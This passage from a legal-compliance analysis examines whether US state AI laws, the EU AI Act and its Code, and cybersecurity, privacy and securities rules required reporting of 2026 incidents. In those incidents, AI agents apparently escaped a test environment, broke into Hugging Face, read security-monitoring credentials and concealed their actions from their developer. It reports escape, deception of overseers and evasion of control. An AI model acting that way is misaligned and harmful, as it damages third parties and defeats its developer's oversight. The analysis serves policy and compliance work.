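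The hardest element to prove is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise risk to some extent, and that an incident with limited losses and no injuries is far from mass casualties. The case for a material increase is stronger now than the one they could make in July, because hundreds of agents had divided up an attack on a real company and carried it out while evading their developer's control. The statute requires that the manner of the deception demonstrate increased risk, but not that a catastrophe was close. It gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

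One possible baseline is the developer's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish. The framework must include the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If an incident leads the company to place a model above such a threshold, it will struggle to claim that the incident showed nothing new. Fortune (2026) reported that within a month of the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had linked its upcoming model Astra to a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Astra did not take part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but a related model attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

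That later attack needs its own analysis, because a developer that checks only the most publicized incident against the law may miss one it has to report. The later attack targeted OpenAI's controls more directly than the Hugging Face intrusion did, although OpenAI could still argue that using stolen credentials is not deception.

Whether the Hugging Face incident fits the deception category is therefore a close call, and it probably depends on the catastrophic risk element. A cautious developer in OpenAI's position would have had reasonable grounds to file a report.

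### California's answer

The state took the opposite view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is plainly right, but it leaves unclear which element was missing here.

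Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Unless his office had seen unpublished evidence, he judged the incident without most of what is now known about the agents' concealment. His view isn't final in any case, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

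At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders have little way to find out because reports are confidential. To them, a company that has found nothing reportable looks the same as one that has ignored the law.

### What a California report involves

The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement, its deadline would have been 4 August. It is harder to say when a developer has "discovered" an incident whose cause is still uncertain.

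The report gives only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, name the affected organisation or describe its safeguards. The office must review the report, but the act gives it no power to demand more information. The developer may file an amended report if it learns something new, which makes it easier to report early, while attribution is incomplete. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can file confidentially through the office's online portal.

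If a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The act doesn't name an agency, so the developer has to choose one that suits the danger. It is unclear whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so it would be safer to send both.

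SB 53's 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and every category of incident except deception requires that harm has already occurred. If an agent got into a hospital's systems and put patients in danger, but had not deceived its developer and no one had yet been hurt, SB 53, read literally, would not require a warning. Any responsible developer would call the hospital and the authorities anyway, but the disclosure would be voluntary.

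Reports to the office are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot get one by filing a request. The exemption does not mention subpoenas. The office and the attorney general may also pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. When sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they do not need the developer's consent. A developer should write its report assuming that federal investigators may read it.

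A developer can still file a report if it thinks an incident falls just short of a critical safety incident, but the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which is awkward to answer if the developer believes it doesn't. The records exemption covers reports "of a critical safety incident", and it is uncertain whether it would also protect a voluntary report of an incident that falls short. The developer could explain which elements of the definition may be present and which it doubts, and ask the office to confirm that it will treat the report as exempt.

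A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to two other violations, which can occur even when an incident is not reportable. The first is failing to follow the company's own published framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must follow the framework even where it promises more than the statute requires. The second is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A developer that publicly plays down an incident to justify not reporting it could therefore be penalized for the statement as well.

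Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a company reassesses its models after an incident, the state may learn the results from these summaries.

The state may also receive reports from employees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. That part of the act defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, including, for example, the theft of model weights that causes property damage. The broader definition does not extend the company's own duty to report.

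### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates her signature on the amendments to 27 March 2026 and describes them as aligning the law with California's. The main difference for incident reporting is the deadline. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. According to City & State New York (2025), legislative leaders won a 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

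Illinois followed in July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the act's duties begin only in 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not delay the section on incident reports, so developers should expect that duty to begin on 1 January 2027.

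The New York column in the table follows the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of models above the same computing threshold |
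| Critical safety incident | Harm from stolen or altered weights, a catastrophic risk or loss of control; or qualifying deception | Same definition | Same definition |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
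| Ordinary recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
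| Public-records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government |

From January, an incident could require reports to four offices in three states. The shorter deadlines will matter most to a developer that is still working out what happened. In the Hugging Face incident, 72 hours from 20 July would have ended on 23 July, while OpenAI was still securing the files of the models involved. But the developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and it can believe that its model broke into a company without believing that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

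Illinois and New York also differ in who receives the report. In Illinois, the attorney general gets it at the same time as the emergency agency, so the official who can sue the developer learns of the incident within three days. New York's office only has to consider passing a report on to the state's attorney general. New York also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so the developer can report promptly without giving up the argument that an outsider caused the incident.

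### Should the threshold be lower?

There are good reasons not to make every strange episode reportable. Models often misbehave in tests, and Arnold and Llerena quote METR's earlier finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If companies had to report every attempt, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. A tight reporting deadline can also take staff away from containing an incident. And if a company has to report only what it discovers, it may have a reason to look less carefully, a problem Arnold and Llerena raise about risk assessments.

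SB 53's opening findings also mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In New York, Governor Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The present threshold mostly requires companies to report disasters that a state would learn about anyway, such as one that kills 50 people. Arnold and Llerena add that the deception category requires developers to answer difficult questions before they report, even though reporting is meant to gather the information needed to answer them.

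A near-miss rule might have covered the events before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents in a test were using the package server as a way into the wider network. If the law had required a report of that discovery within 72 hours, California would have received it by 30 June, eleven days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the intrusion.

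An earlier report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff knew about the activity and let the test continue, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to stop a test. But an employee would have had to explain that decision in writing to someone outside the company, which might have brought the evidence to a more senior manager.

On balance, the threshold is too high for a report that requires so little. Even if all 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's complaint were reportable, a company of OpenAI's size could file that many short notices. The risk that companies will stop looking for incidents is more serious, so a lower threshold would work better alongside a duty to monitor models during testing.

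Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice for a wide range of incidents and detailed disclosure for a narrower range. They would have developers report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also let companies send the details after an emergency is over, and give agencies the power to ask for them. Without that power, a lower threshold would bring California more reports but not the details it needs, such as how the sandbox was built, what the prompts permitted and how quickly the developer told the affected organisation.

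### Proposals to widen California's law

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's August statement that the state should amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. OpenAI described these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would fit that description, which does not require a death, injury or billion-dollar loss. In the quoted passage, OpenAI does not say that developers would have to report what they found to the state.

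Engadget presents the statement as a reversal, saying OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. The bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. As its author, he has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim because the bill never became law.

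Newsom's order of 18 September told two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to expand the incidents that companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted by CalMatters). It also asked for recommendations on outside evaluators and on a way to shut models down in an emergency. The order did not itself change companies' reporting duties.

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. The report has no legal force. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the act as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They argue that California needs to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. They defend SB 53 as a first step but say it should not be the last. One contributor has since joined the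 Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

The recommendations that Newsom had ordered came out on 18 November. The advisers included Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three academics, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Random Lengths News lists proposals to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown. None of these binds a developer unless the state turns it into law. Two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, are already law. They deal with the organisations that verify and audit AI systems, and CalMatters reports that companies do not have to use those organisations. Neither bill changes what counts as a critical safety incident.

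Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This procedure is narrower than Newsom's spokesperson suggested in defending the law as "designed to be updated". It doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so lowering that threshold will take a new bill. New York's regulator has more discretion, because the RAISE Act lets it consider making rules that require further information after a critical safety incident.

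## Checking the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents when the 2026 intrusions happened, and it covers several kinds of harm that the American state laws leave out. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives developers five days to report a serious cyberattack. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model being tested before release, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking.

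### Who must report, and to whom

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to a set of questions and answers from the European Commission (2024), a model belongs to this class if it is very capable or has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for some other reason. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU law can apply to a developer that SB 53 doesn't cover.

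These providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The article doesn't define when a national report is appropriate. A developer whose model entered systems in one member state would be wise to ask the AI Office which national authority should receive a copy.

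The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have a transitional period, so a developer should check the release date of each model involved.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a client alert, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

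1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible.
3. Someone infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The word "indirectly" extends the health category to cases where a hospital shuts down its network after a break-in and the delay harms a patient. The infrastructure category covers only irreversible disruption, so it would probably exclude an incident in which an agent took a power company's control room offline for an hour.

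For hacking, the category on fundamental rights probably matters most. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so an intrusion that exposes people's records may qualify even if nobody is injured. The property category has no minimum loss, unlike California's $1 billion threshold, but it doesn't specify whether stolen code or data counts as property.

The Act does not define "incident", as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in draft guidance on Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. That guidance explicitly excludes Article 55, so it gives developers of general-purpose models little help.

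Another small difficulty is that the definition concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface or tools. In preliminary guidance, the European Commission considers that an agent will typically be an AI system containing a general-purpose model, so harm done by an agent can trigger the model provider's duty.

### The Code's deadlines

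The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas the Act requires only that providers report them "without undue delay." Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission (2025) published it on 10 July 2025. The reporting commitment is in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

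The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not automatically a breach of the Act, even for a signatory, but it would be good evidence of undue delay.

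| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Is this harm in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

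Each period runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which the commitment does not explain.

The five-day deadline covers "(self-)exfiltration", the Code's term for both a thief stealing a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out. The deadline applies even if nobody has been hurt, unlike under the three American state laws.

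The deadlines also apply if a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood", but has not confirmed, that its model caused the harm. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so on that reading its first report was due by 25 July.

It may have met that date. On 31 July a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July, which implies it told the Commission within about a day of making the link. But the official described bilateral contact, which may not have included everything the Code requires in a first report.

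### What the reports contain

The first report has to cover:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the material that shows its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

This is far more than California requires. However, companies give this information only to the best of their knowledge and note in the report what they do not yet know. A developer can therefore state that its model took part and leave open whether a person directed it.

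The root cause analysis can come later. It must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that led to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. It must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all of this information within 60 days after that.

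The commitment doesn't say when that is. For the Hugging Face intrusion, it could be 13 July, when the platform locked the agents out, or late August, when OpenAI explained the cause. A developer should tell the AI Office which date it is using and why.

Companies may combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first one, which would have suited Anthropic's three intrusions. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for outsiders to report incidents to them or to the authorities. An organisation that finds an agent in its systems can therefore report it directly to the AI Office.

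The AI Office can also learn of near misses through updates to Model Reports. Signatories give it a Model Report for each model they place on the market, which includes their justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable. They have agreed to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, and the Code's examples include near misses involving the model "or a similar model". A company has five business days to send an update after approving it. OpenAI might have needed to make such an update because of what its responders learned about the package server on 27 June. None of the state laws has an equivalent provision.

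### Is a break-in serious if nobody is hurt?

Someone reading only the Code's deadlines would conclude that a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if it causes none of the other listed harms, because the deadlines cover such breaches alongside deaths and damaged infrastructure. A separate deadline for breaches would arguably be pointless if a breach counted only when it also caused one of those harms.

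But the Code's glossary provides that the Act's own definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity. The five-day deadline would still have an effect under this narrower reading. If a cyberattack caused serious harm to property, for instance, the developer would have five days to report it rather than 15. Latham & Watkins counts the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

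On the narrower reading, the Hugging Face intrusion has to fit one of the Act's four categories. Nobody has reported an injury, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. It is uncertain whether the intrusion fits the property category, because nobody has estimated the value of the stolen code and credentials.

The category on fundamental rights seems more likely to apply. If the private data that the agents took included personal data about people in the EU, the intrusion may have led to an infringement of data protection law, which the next section covers. The definition depends on whether the AI system led to the infringement, whoever committed it, so the category could still apply even if, as OpenAI might argue, any failure to protect the data was Hugging Face's.

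An agent that guessed the password to an empty test server, looked around and left would probably fall outside both the Act and the Code. Many cases between that one and the Hugging Face case are arguable, and a signatory that spends five days arguing will miss the deadline. It is better to report any substantial break-in and say that the company doubts whether it qualifies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that this principle has yet to be proven in practice.

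### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8), which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of internal deployment, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

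Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape counts as putting it into service. He has a point, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

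An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Euronews reported that the incident affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

The official's position makes practical sense but is hard to find in the wording of the exclusion, which depends on the type of activity and when it happens, not on where its effects are felt. The best legal argument for the position is probably that breaking into a stranger's production systems isn't testing, even if it began during a test.

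Other parts of the Act give the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Under Recital 115, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reporting duty arises if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Both passages are also compatible with the exclusion, because companies keep developing models after release.

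Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This helps the Commission less than it appears to, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had planned a test that was cut off from the internet. Apollo Research argues that the exclusion ends when a company first deploys a model, even if only internally. That would matter if a developer's staff were already using an unreleased model for daily work, such as writing code.

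The dispute may matter less in the Hugging Face case than the coverage suggests, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. If OpenAI was offering the model in the EU, the exclusion for activity before release no longer applied to it. The model accounted for only about 5% of the agents, but the Code covers indirect as well as direct involvement. OpenAI could argue that the version under test, with its safeguards off, was not the one it had released, but this argument is weak because Article 55 regulates the model and not just the product built around it.

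If the unreleased research model had acted alone, Scannell's reading would be the stronger one, unless that model was a later version of one already on sale. A developer should therefore identify every model that took part before deciding that the Act does not apply.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has asked

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

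The Hugging Face intrusion happened after the duty to report began but before the Commission gained the power to fine. The Commission may therefore struggle to punish a late first report that was due on 25 July. It is better placed to punish anything a company failed to do from August onwards, including sending updates.

The Commission's first requests for information went out in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies, following the hacking incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them. It also describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security and went to an undisclosed number of developers. The other concerned copyright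 and summaries of training data and went to more than 30 companies. If that is right, Borak's figure does not refer to companies questioned about hacking.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models in use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

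The Commission then asked the companies about the incidents themselves on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although Bloomberg dates the questions to October. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

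Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth incident supports her point. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident does not cover incidents the developer never notices.

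Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. They said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests the case would concern more than late reports. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

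Mondaq describes the Commission's requests as legally binding. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company should therefore check its reply against its earlier incident reports, including any figures it has since revised.

### Who else may see a report

Article 55 places everything a developer submits under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as national security and the conduct of criminal proceedings. The EU's general rules on access to documents also apply. They let the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

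The AI Office may share reports with national authorities, because Article 78 preserves the exchange of information between the Commission and member states. Articles 55 and 78 neither expressly require the Office to send a report to the police nor forbid it outright. Article 78 also preserves any obligation to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a prosecutor in France or Germany might obtain a report through national procedure, from the developer if not from the authorities.

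The article allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU under an agreement that protects it. That provision does not mention police forces, so the FBI would normally need another legal way to get the information.

A developer should mark its trade secrets and avoid naming customers or employees unless the report requires it. The Code allows developers to remove information, possibly including some personal data, where other EU law requires it. But they cannot rely on confidentiality to keep the rest of the report from a European prosecutor.

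## Checking cybersecurity, privacy and securities law

The AI laws apply to a developer because it built the model. Older laws apply to companies for other reasons, such as running important infrastructure, holding personal data, being listed on a stock market or making software. These older laws nearly always require the organisation that was broken into to report. A developer still needs to check whether each law places the duty on that organisation, on the source of the intrusion, or on both. If its agent broke into a stranger's systems, the developer will often owe no report under these laws, unless the incident also affected its own systems, data or products.

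### United States law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create the broadest federal duty, but it isn't in force yet. As Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) explains, the statute sets the core duties and leaves key details to a rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber-defence agency, has to write that rule. Covered companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

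According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. A federal rule this costly normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have to file reports before January 2027.

CISA's 2024 proposal covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses, along with some smaller ones that meet extra criteria. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The large AI developers would be among them unless the final rule is much narrower. But National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the duty to report arises when a company "experiences" a covered incident. Hugging Face experienced the July intrusion, so even with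 CIRCIA in force, OpenAI would have had no duty to report what happened on Hugging Face's systems, although it knew more about the cause.

Securities law leads to a similar result. Listed US companies use Form 8-K to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Item 1.05, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (roughly, that a reasonable investor would consider it important). The company must not delay that decision unreasonably.

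The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events "on or conducted through" a company's information systems, but only if they jeopardise the company's own systems or the information in them. An attack launched from a developer's machines that endangered only another company's systems would not meet it. A listed developer, such as Meta or Google's parent Alphabet, might still have to tell investors that its agent had broken into another company if lawsuits or lost customers made the break-in material. It would normally do so in its regular financial reports, without the four-day deadline. A privately held developer has no duty under Item 1.05.

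The US Attorney General can postpone an Item 1.05 filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An investigator's wish to keep the incident confidential does not meet that standard by itself. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it.

Every state also has a data-breach law, which generally requires a business that owns or licenses personal information to tell the people affected when someone acquires it without authorisation. A business that only stores the data must tell the owner. Most of these laws list the information they cover, such as a name together with a Social Security number, so the theft of source code doesn't trigger them. Since January 2026, California has given businesses 30 days to notify its residents. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also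 send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general. Unlike the SEC's rule, California's law allows a delay to protect an ordinary criminal investigation.

A developer that sells to the government may have further duties under its contracts. The main example is DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in US defence contracts, which requires a contractor to report a cyber incident affecting a system that holds protected defence information within 72 hours of discovering the incident. The clause binds contractors that handle such information even if they have no security clearance, although Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes the defence duty as one for contractors with clearances.

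The clause defines an incident by its effect on the system, regardless of who caused it. If a contractor's own agent got into a protected system, the contractor could not wait for attribution before reporting, and it would have to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. But the clause concerns the contractor's systems, not an unrelated party's. Other agencies have their own clauses, so a developer should list its contractual duties before an incident occurs.

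### European law on personal data and networks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main reporting duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Unauthorised viewing counts as a breach, even if the intruder copies nothing. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high.

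A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach. AI developers are often processors for their business customers, so a breach of a developer's systems could require it to notify many of them.

If an agent copies customer records from another organization's system, that organization is normally the data controller and has to report the breach. Having to report a breach doesn't mean the organization broke the law. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate.

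If the GDPR applies to the developer, the developer may be easier to fault, because it would struggle to find a legal basis for copying an unrelated company's customer records. An infringement by either company could bring the incident within the AI Act's fundamental-rights category. The developer could argue that it was never the controller because it never decided to collect the data. That argument is weaker once the developer finds the records in its logs and chooses to keep them, even as evidence. It is then probably the controller of that copy, and would have to assess and report any leak of it as its own breach.

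NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include cloud computing but not AI development as such. When an incident significantly affects its services, a covered organisation must send a national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due one month after the fuller notice.

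NIS2 comes closest to requiring a report from the company where an attack originated, because an incident can be significant if it could cause considerable damage to others. If a cloud provider's AI agents took over one of its servers and used it to attack other companies, the provider might have to report the incident partly because of the damage to those companies. But the incident would still have to affect the provider's services. OpenAI's package server was an internal research machine, so this argument would be hard to apply to the July intrusion.

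### Software flaws and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices on the EU market. Its reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026, apply to manufacturers. If an agent breaks into a company through a flaw in purchased software, the software's manufacturer has to report the flaw. The AI developer has this duty only for its own products.

A manufacturer must report a flaw once it is "actively exploited". The official text on EUR-Lex requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The text does not define "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether the term covers an AI agent that nobody told to attack. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) states that finding a new flaw does not trigger the duty unless there is evidence of malicious exploitation. A manufacturer could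 therefore argue that it has nothing to report until someone finds a human attacker.

That argument is weak because the duty exists so that response teams can protect users of the flawed software, who are in the same danger whether the intruder was a person or an agent. The act's recitals exclude flaws found in good-faith testing to improve the security of the system owner and its users, but breaking into a stranger's servers is not such testing. A test that stays inside the sandbox is different. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that flaws found in routine security testing are not reportable unless there is evidence of exploitation.

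Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, even if no malicious actor is involved. An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code running in the product. An AI developer could have to report such an incident if its agents got into the systems it uses to build or update a product it sells in the EU. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, but the manufacturer doesn't need to have determined the cause. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the incident and any steps they can take to protect themselves.

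### When the developer is also a victim

In July, agents also took over OpenAI's package server and read stored credentials. Under most of the laws above, these events matter more to OpenAI than anything its agents did at Hugging Face, because the agents entered OpenAI's own systems.

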